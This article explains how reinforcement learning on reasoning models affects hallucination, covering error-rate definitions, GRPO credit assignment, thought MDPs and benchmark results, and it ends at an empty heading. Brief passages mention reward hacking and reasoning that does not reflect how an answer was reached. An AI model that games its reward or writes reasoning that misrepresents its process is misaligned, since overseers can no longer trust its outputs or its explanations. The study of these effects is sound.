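# Reinforcement learning on a language model's reasoning, and its effect on hallucination

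## Hallucination, reasoning text and how errors are counted

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, often at great length, before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of text that scored highly more likely. OpenAI released an early reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The method has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Language models also have an older fault: they state false things fluently and confidently. Whether the new training makes them fabricate less is a separate question.

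Reasoning might be expected to reduce hallucination, since a model that works through a question first has more chance to register that it lacks the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more of the test's short factual questions unattempted than the company's ordinary models did, and suggested that reasoning might have let them recognize when they lacked an answer. A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but also describes a dispute. Yao and colleagues found that imitation training followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after imitation training. Comparing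 these findings requires knowing what each group counted as a hallucination and what it divided the errors by, because a different denominator alone can turn a fall in the hallucination rate into a rise.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination, also called a fabrication, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

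That is a false claim about the world, and catching it takes a record from outside the conversation. Other hallucinations contradict a source that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine in 2019, when the article being summarized said the regulator approved it. A reader can catch this error by checking the article. Sometimes the question itself is enough to show that the answer is wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials.

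Researchers often call these two kinds extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination, or errors of factuality and of faithfulness. In work on reasoning models, however, "faithfulness" usually means the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Some researchers do not count every false answer as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or input, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter. For example, a user might ask in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and a model whose training data end in September 2023 might answer Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the games that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that places the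 2024 games in Cape Town and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were in fact held there.

The definition separates not knowing something from making it up, but it is hard to apply. Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. Many experiments use the simpler method of comparing answers with a reference list, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a failed match may only mean that the list lacked a valid alternative wording.

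Reasoning models also show another kind of error, an invalid or invented step on the way to the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, use "reasoning hallucination" for reasoning that is logically coherent but contains factual errors and leads to a persuasive, wrong conclusion. One of their tests inserted a plausible but irrelevant remark into school mathematics problems, which the model could wrongly use in its calculation. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, also includes "procedural hallucination", in which the statements in the response are all true but the model reached them by flawed reasoning or without any basis in its training data. A response with a right final answer can therefore be a hallucination under the second definition but not the first. This difference matters a good deal when training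 scores only the answer, because a right answer reached by luck still earns the full reward.

### How a language model learns to reason

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's probabilities to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text.

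Pretraining alone produces fabrication. Spelling follows patterns, and the names of capital cities appear often, so a model rarely gets either wrong. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once, in an obituary. The model learns that a date follows "was born on" but has no basis for choosing which date. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the hallucination rate in a simplified version of this situation. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know". It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

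Later stages, together called post-training, try among other things to repair this. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of example outputs, which the model learns to imitate without having its own attempts scored. If a stronger model wrote the examples, the procedure is called distillation, and it can teach a small model to reason at length without any reinforcement learning of its own. Fine-tuning on facts that are new to a model can encourage it to make things up, and Bang and colleagues list this among the sources of hallucination.

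In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In the most common version, the reward depends only on the final answer, but the update also acts on everything the model writes before it, which is called reasoning text or chain of thought.

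Developers usually train reasoning models with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, a combination Hu and colleagues describe as the dominant recipe. When DeepSeek built R1, its researchers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced poorly structured text in a mixture of languages. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed these problems.

### Counting errors

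Suppose two models are asked the same 100 factual questions. Model A gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines to answer 5. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 50. A response that declines to answer, usually with some version of "I don't know", is called an abstention.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers, out of all questions) | 50% | 40% |
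| Abstention rate (abstentions, out of all questions) | 5% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 90% (45 of 50) | 17% (10 of 60) |
| Wrong answers, out of attempts | 47% (45 of 95) | 20% (10 of 50) |

Each of the last three rows has been called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides wrong answers by all questions, which measures how often a user should expect a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, divide by the questions the model did not get right, to measure how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Bang and colleagues divide by attempts, which measures how far to trust an answer the model has given.

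All three rates favor model B, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose further training brings model A to 80 right answers, 19 wrong answers and one abstention. Wrong answers fall from 45% to 19% of all questions, but rise from 90% to 95% of the questions not answered correctly. One could truthfully report that hallucination more than halved or that it got worse, depending on the rate used.

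The rate per attempt can also mislead, since a model that attempted only five questions and got one wrong would match model B's 20%. Bang and colleagues therefore also report a false refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declines although the answer should be in its training data. To rank models, Jackson and colleagues prefer a single index, right answers minus wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. Model A scores 5 and model B scores 30. They acknowledge an odd result, which is that a model that abstained on everything would score 0, and this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

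*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines the hallucination rate by cases where a model answered but should have abstained, and counts a correct abstention as accurate. This definition requires someone to decide beforehand which questions the model should answer, and the table does not contain that information. In one of the paper's tests, none of the 100 questions came with supporting evidence, so any answer counted as a hallucination, even a true one.

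### Where the errors could go

A model that gives fewer wrong answers on a test may be fabricating less, or it may now be making errors where the test does not check for them.

A model's reasoning text can contain errors even when its final answer is correct. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) give the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" but places the mountain in Arizona in its reasoning. Across the six open models they trained, between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning text contained a false fact. Counting only wrong final answers misses these errors. How much they matter depends on who reads the reasoning and how it is used in further training.

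A model can also make fewer errors on one task and more on another, for example by improving at mathematics but getting worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models struggled to decline such questions, a difficulty less common among other models. Errors can also shift between questions within a single test. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) examines questions that a model answers correctly without reasoning and incorrectly after it. If reasoning corrects as many answers as it makes wrong, the average score stays the same and the shift is hard to see.

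Abstentions rise by 45 from model A to model B, while wrong answers fall by 35 and right answers by 10. A skeptic can fairly object that B has learned nothing. Bang and colleagues themselves note that abstaining prevents hallucinated content without adding factual knowledge. Others count the change as a real reduction in hallucination because they consider a wrong answer worse than none. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and Kalai and colleagues base their 2026 proposals on that ranking. A confident false date gives the reader no reason to look elsewhere, as "I don't know" would.

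The value of the exchange depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, model A scores 50 − 45L and model B scores 40 − 10L, so B scores higher when L exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. In general, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, so no single value of L suits every question.

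They also tested a simple way to reduce errors by abstaining more often. A model answers a question twice, checks whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%, and accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would therefore place the abstaining version lower, even though it makes about a third as many errors. Losing right answers is still a real drawback, and the totals are not enough to determine whether a model that abstains more has lost the facts or can still produce them.

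A model can also make fewer errors in a long answer by leaving out the dates, names and figures it would probably get wrong, but the answer then contains less information. Bang and colleagues measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that the reference supports, and warn that if precision is the only measure, a model can score better by writing a short paragraph. They therefore also measure recall, the number of supported claims out of a target of 32, and combine the two in a harmonic mean. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 75%, a recall of 47% and a combined score of 58%. An answer with only 4 claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a combined score of 22%.

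## How training treats thoughts as actions

Training can remove errors or move them to places that tests don't cover, depending on what is rewarded and which tokens the reward makes more likely. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action, whether it is part of the answer or the reasoning before it. Training therefore makes a thought more or less likely in the same way as a move in a game.

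### Writing as a series of decisions

Researchers use a Markov decision process to describe a series of choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) apply this description to text. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus all the tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and its only effect is to add that token to the text. Choosing "seven" always adds "seven", whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of token.

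An outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, where the scoring program reads the finished output $y$ and returns a number $R(x,y)$. (A step reward also pays out at the end of each reasoning step.) Training tries to maximize the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they define. $D$ is the collection of training questions, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions from $D$ and outputs from the policy. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $J$ is the model's accuracy on the training questions. The content of a thought affects $J$ only through the answer.

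Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, that a policy can overfit to the reward function, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty keeps the model's output close to what pretraining produced, including its errors.

### From one reward to a thousand tokens

A scoring program returns a number, but its calculation offers no direct route back to the model's parameters. The policy gradient solves this problem by adjusting the probabilities of the tokens that the model sampled:

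$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest. So $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction that most quickly makes token $a_t$ more likely after the text $s_t$. $T$ is the number of tokens in the output. The sum appears because the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

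$A$ is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. The update makes the sampled tokens more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled output makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Murphy puts the cost at about twice the time and memory of training the policy alone. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, instead samples a group of outputs for the same question, often about eight, and compares them with each other:

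$$\hat A^{\,j}=\frac{R^{\,j}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$R^{\,j}$ is the reward of output number $j$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO assigns $\hat A^{\,j}$ to every token in output $j$.

Suppose a model has to subtract the year of Mozart's death from the year of Schubert's birth. Mozart died in 1791 and Schubert was born in 1797, so the answer is 6. The model writes four outputs.

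| Output | Mozart's death, in the reasoning | Schubert's birth, in the reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1790 | 1796 | 6 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 1791 | 1798 | 7 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 1791 | 1795 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1791 | 1797 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct output gets 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and the others get −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Output 1 has the correct answer because both its dates are a year too early and the errors cancel. Every token in it gets +1.73, including the two invented dates. Output 4 has both dates right but gets −0.58 on every token because it fails at the subtraction. In this group, training makes a false date for Mozart's death more likely and the true date less likely.

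Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. The tokens of a correct output get +2.65 if it is the only correct one in eight, but only +0.38 if seven of the eight are correct. Murphy explains that the division lets a hard question with a low average reward still produce an update. However, a single success on a hard question is also more likely to be luck than one of seven successes on an easy question. If all the outputs are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how much of the content is made up.

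The full GRPO objective, for a group of $G$ outputs, adds two safeguards:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\min\Big(\rho_t^{\,j}\hat A^{\,j},\;\text{clip}(\rho_t^{\,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A^{\,j}\Big)$$

The ratio $\rho_t^{\,j}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the model by removing the benefit of raising this ratio above $1+\epsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or lowering it below $1-\epsilon$ when the advantage is negative, where $\epsilon$ is, for example, 0.2. Dividing by the output's length $T_j$ stops long outputs from dominating the update, but it also means that each token in a wrong output of 2,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong output of 200.

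Murphy notes that GRPO estimates the value of only the starting point, which is the question, so it gives no separate credit to intermediate states. He calls the method "statistically quite inefficient" for this reason.

### DeepSeek-R1's two rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, with GRPO on mathematics and programming questions. The model received an accuracy reward if a program verified its final answer, and a format reward for putting its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. The program did not grade the reasoning between the markers.

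Neither reward measures hallucination. An invented theorem between the two markers gets the same format reward as a real one, and it affects the accuracy reward only if it changes the answer. Murphy reports that R1-Zero did very well on mathematics and programming benchmarks but less well on more general reasoning, which was another reason DeepSeek added the fine-tuning in R1.

### Why a model would learn to write ungraded text

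It is not obvious why training should produce thoughts if the checker ignores them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) addresses this with a thought MDP, an extension of the Markov decision process that separates the text the checker scores from the text it ignores.

The environment state $s$ is the question plus the part of the response that the checker will grade. The thought state $\tau$ is the rest of what the model has written. An environment action adds a token to the graded response. A thought action adds a token to the thoughts, earns no reward and leaves $s$ unchanged. The policy depends on both $s$ and $\tau$, so a thought can change only what the model writes later.

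Hanna and Corrado also apply a discount $\gamma$, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. They then prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If it took $k$ thought actions before answering, its value would be $\gamma^k$ times the value of answering, so it could do better by giving the same answer immediately.

Thinking can therefore emerge only in an imperfect policy, one that answers better after some thoughts than without them. Write $v(s,\tau)$ for the expected reward from a given point, and $q(s,\tau,a)$ for the expected reward if the next action is $a$. An exact improvement step switches from answering to a thought action that leads to $\tau'$ when

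$$\gamma\,v(s,\tau')>q(s,\tau,a)\quad\text{for every environment action }a.$$

For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and suppose the best immediate answer is right 30% of the time, so answering immediately is worth 0.3. If one thought raises the chance of being right to 60%, thinking is worth 0.594, which is better than answering immediately. If it raises the chance only to 30.2%, thinking is worth 0.299, which is slightly worse. The same comparison determines when to stop, since another thought has to add more value than the discount removes.

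The result assumes that rewards are never negative and that some positive reward can be reached from every state. With negative rewards, a model could learn to keep thinking just to postpone a penalty.

The starting policy matters a great deal because the model must already respond usefully to its own thoughts. Hanna and Corrado tested this by giving 11 open models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, first asking for the total directly and then appending the correct running totals to the prompt. The running totals raised accuracy for every model, from 5% to 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b, which had the lowest accuracy with running totals. But the supplied thoughts were all correct and left only the last addition to do. The experiment shows that good thoughts help these models, but it does not test whether training would select good thoughts over bad ones.

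Other evidence also suggests that the starting policy matters. Murphy describes a general consensus that R1's base model had already seen long reasoning and self-correction in its training data and that reinforcement learning amplified them, although many people were struck when R1 appeared that these patterns seemed to arise spontaneously during training. He cites an experiment in which a base model without these patterns did not acquire them from reinforcement learning.

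Another experiment by Hanna and Corrado shows that a thought can be useful without resembling an argument. They trained a small model to imitate an agent moving around a five-by-five grid. The symbol A preceded trips to the lower right corner, and B preceded trips to the upper left. The researchers then rewarded the model only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. It learned to output A, go to the first corner, output B and go to the second. It learned this much faster than a copy that could not output the symbols, and models without the earlier training never learned it. Training reinforced the symbol A, which is neither true nor false, because of what the model did after writing it.

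### Does an outcome reward favor coherent reasoning?

A defender of outcome rewards can say that the Mozart example is bad luck. Over many samples, true dates lead to the right answer more often than false ones, so the accidents average out. The mathematics supports this because, apart from GRPO's rescaling, the average push on a token is the chance of a reward after writing it, minus the average chance over all the tokens the model might have written there.

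Suppose the model writes the true date, 1791, in half its samples and a false one, 1790, in the other half. It reaches a right answer in 60% of the samples with 1791 and 10% of those with 1790. The overall average is 35%, so samples with the true date do 25 percentage points better than average and those with the false date do 25 points worse. With enough samples, GRPO makes the model more likely to write the true date, even though it never checks the date itself. In a long calculation, where most mistakes ruin the result, an outcome reward should therefore favor steps that follow from each other.

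This defense does not cover false statements that make no difference to the answer, because the same formula gives them an average push of zero. The model that placed Mount Everest in Arizona still answered correctly, so an outcome reward would not correct the error.

A false statement in the reasoning can even make a correct answer more likely. For example, a training question might ask whether Rome or New York is farther north. A model with a rough sense of the order might write "Rome is at 45 degrees, New York at 40" and correctly answer Rome, although Rome is at about 42. If writing made-up latitudes leads to more correct answers than answering directly, training makes the model do it more often. An outcome reward reinforces whatever text raises the chance of a rewarded answer, so it favors coherent reasoning only where coherence raises that chance.

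Coherent reasoning can also reach a false conclusion. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's parliament meets in the capital" together imply that the parliament meets in Sydney. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because the capital is Canberra. A mathematics problem usually states its premises, so careful reasoning helps a lot. A factual question often depends on a premise that the model has to recall and cannot infer. If none of the sampled outputs contains the right premise, they may all fail, and the group then produces no update. Higher scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about how often a model fabricates facts.

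Pan and colleagues attribute the difficulty of assigning credit to the use of a single reward at the end. They treat three problems as symptoms of one tension between maximizing a proxy for good reasoning and reasoning well: wrongly assigned credit, a bias toward length, and reasoning that does not reflect the answer's real source.

### Thoughts as hidden variables

Statisticians often explain something they observe by means of something they do not, which they call a hidden or latent variable. Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *BRiTE*, treat thoughts in this way. A prompt $x$ leads to a thought $z$, the prompt and thought lead to an answer $y$, and an evaluation signal $o$ records whether the result is good:

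$$P(z,y,o\mid x)=P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)\,P(o\mid x,z,y)$$

BRiTE is designed to raise the probability of a correct answer, summed over every thought that could lead to it. Nobody can list all possible thoughts, so BRiTE alternates between two steps. It first uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write the thoughts that best account for the known correct answer. It then fine-tunes the original model on those thoughts together with the correct answers.

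Suppose a model can write only two thoughts, M and N. It writes M 30% of the time and then answers correctly in 90% of cases. It writes N 70% of the time and then answers correctly in 10% of cases. The probability of writing M and answering correctly is therefore 0.27, and the probability for N is 0.07. M comes before 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of the correct answers. Fine-tuning on the samples with correct answers moves M from 30% of the model's thoughts toward 79%.

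In one version of the first step, the reward is $\log P(z,y^*\mid x)$, the log of the probability that the model gives to the thought $z$ and the correct answer $y^*$ together. A thought scores well if the model gives it a high probability and if it makes the correct answer likely. A common misconception can meet both conditions. Because this step starts from the known answer, it can also produce a justification after the fact. The formula can include a signal $o$ that grades the thought itself, but the version that relies on verified answers does not use $o$ that way.

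Zhong and colleagues tested BRiTE on mathematics, science and programming. With Gemma-1.1-7B, BRiTE raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49.0% to 59.2%. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by people gave 57.5%, and fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts gave 58.4%. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on human reasoning did slightly better than BRiTE, at 52.8% compared with 52.2%. These benchmarks score final answers, so they do not show whether the model's reasoning contained more or fewer false statements than the human reasoning it replaced.

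### Rewarding thoughts that predict text

All these methods need questions with known answers, which are scarce outside mathematics and programming. Ordinary text is plentiful, and the next word in it is always known. Training can therefore reward a thought if it helps the model predict that word.

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, trained a model to write short thoughts after every token of web text. Each thought's reward was the log-probability of the next several true tokens after it, minus the average for the other thoughts sampled at the same point. Without any training on the test tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) later used reinforcement learning to return such a model to ordinary next-token prediction, without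 written thoughts.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a simpler reward. The model reasons at length, then predicts how the text continues. The prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Before training, they used a smaller model to pick out the tokens that were hard to predict. On the hardest group of test tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% for the starting model predicting directly to 23.8% for the trained model reasoning first. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

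Dong and colleagues argue that the method promotes "deeper understanding" over memorizing the next token, and that an exact-match rule leaves little room for reward hacking. One of their sample thoughts is a reason to doubt the first claim. Given a passage on vector magnitude that breaks off after "go over some", the model considers which words commonly follow that phrase and lists "examples", "steps" and "methods". The reasoning is sensible, but it is about how textbooks are worded and has little to do with vectors.

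Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that measures how much a thought helps:

$$r(c)=\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(w\mid h,c)}{p_{\text{copy}}(w\mid h)}$$

Here $w$ is the real next token, $h$ is the text before it and $c$ is the thought. The numerator is the probability the model gives to the real token after the thought. The denominator is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives to the same token without the thought. If the copy gives the real token a probability of 20% and the thought raises this to 50%, the reward is log(2.5), or about 0.92. If the thought lowers it to 10%, the reward is about −0.69. Hatamizadeh and colleagues let the copy lag behind the model partly to discourage reward hacking. The update changes the model only through the tokens of its thoughts.

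RLP's reward can discourage invention where Reinforcement Pre-Training's does not. For example, a sentence might give the birthday of an obscure person, with the date treated as a single token. The model has no information about the date, so without a thought it gives each of 365 days the same probability. A thought that states July 3 raises that day's probability to 90% and leaves 10% for the rest. Under Reinforcement Pre-Training, predicting July 3 has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the reward, the same as any other date, so inventing a date doesn't reduce the expected reward. Under RLP, the thought earns about 5.8 if July 3 is right and about −2.3 if it is wrong, for an average of roughly −2.3. A thought that left the date open would earn about zero.

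In principle, then, RLP's reward discourages unfounded certainty. But RLP compares thoughts within a group, so the penalty has an effect only if some thoughts in the group contain no invented claims. If every thought states a wrong date with equal confidence, all the rewards are equal and the update is zero. Neither method checks whether the training text is true, so a thought that helps predict a false claim on a web page is rewarded as much as one that helps predict a true claim in an encyclopedia.

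Hatamizadeh and colleagues' main results concern mathematics and science. RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B's average benchmark score from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary further pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the RLP model scored 42.5% and the model with further pretraining scored 39.9%. With equal computing budgets, RLP averaged 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7%. A 12-billion-parameter model improved from 42.8% to 61.3% overall, but its score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2% and recovered only after post-training.

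Dong and colleagues measured next-token accuracy and multiple-choice knowledge, and the main tests of Quiet-STaR covered mathematics and common sense. None of these tests measured how often the model hallucinates, so a model could score higher on any of them while inventing either more or less in its thoughts.

### Successors, and one measurement of factuality

Later methods vary what the model predicts and where it reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards reasoning about the next segment of text instead of the next token, and reports gains in general and mathematical reasoning. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies prediction rewards to looped models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. The trained model scored 0.06 points higher than its starting model on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 0.77 points higher on a set of school science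 questions.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) used another language model as a judge. A large model first inserted thoughts into ordinary text, and a smaller one learned to imitate the result. The smaller model then wrote its own thoughts and a continuation, and received a reward of 1 if the judge found the continuation close enough to the original text and 0 if not. A judge can accept a correct paraphrase, which an exact-match rule would reject. After further training on mathematics questions, the model averaged 38% on five mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 12% for a model that had only the mathematics training. Like the tests of RLP, these benchmarks do not measure hallucination.

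The same paper reports a separate experiment on factuality, in which the model wrote continuations without thoughts. The judge checked each continuation for false statements and scored it 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The reward was this score added to a separate score for general quality. The average score on five factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary further pretraining.

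Part of that gain may reflect the judge's preferences, since the model that gave the rewards also graded most of the tests. It did not grade TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, where scores on the two versions rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. This suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than the average implies. Tan and colleagues also found that training for either safety or factuality did not improve the other, and concluded that a developer who wants both must reward both.

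## Effects on factual accuracy when only the final answer is rewarded

Most reasoning models never receive a reward for factuality. Their developers train them mainly on problems with checkable answers and hope that careful reasoning will carry over to questions about the world. Two studies that compared reasoning models with ordinary ones seem to disagree about whether it does. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reported that the full training recipe generally reduced hallucination, while Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reported a dramatic increase after reasoning training.

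### Accuracy under three training recipes

Yao and colleagues asked released models short factual questions, with no documents to consult. They used 17,944 questions from TriviaQA and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, which are much harder because its makers chose them to be difficult for GPT-4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each comparison model, then for the reasoning model.

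| Training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
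| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
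| Distillation alone | Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Distillation alone | Llama-3.3-70B → R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Distillation alone | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with the full recipe scored higher than their comparison models on both tests, mostly by small margins. Reinforcement learning alone lowered five of the six scores, and MiMo-7B gave two thirds fewer right answers on TriviaQA. Distillation raised some scores and lowered others, but the average across the two tests fell for all five models, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

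Some of the lost accuracy comes from failing to answer rather than from fabrication. DeepMath-Zero, for example, sometimes repeated one idea until it ran out of space. The training also does not seem to have simply overwritten the facts. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA though its parameters moved by only about 0.00004 on average, while GLM-4-Z1-32B gained almost 3 points though its parameters moved by about 0.0115, nearly 300 times as far. Yao and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning is unstable without prior fine-tuning.

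The choice of comparison models may explain part of the pattern. R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that Yao and colleagues lacked the resources to run, so they compared R1 with V3, a finished chat model. They also compared GLM-4-Z1-9B with a chat model, because its starting model is not public, and Qwen3-32B with itself. For every model trained by reinforcement learning alone or by distillation, they list a pretrained model as the baseline. Chat training often teaches a model to decline some questions, which lowers its accuracy, whereas a pretrained model shown three answered examples will usually guess. The models with the full recipe may therefore have had easier baselines to beat. This can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-4-Z1-32B also improved on a pretrained model.

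### Confidence and correctness

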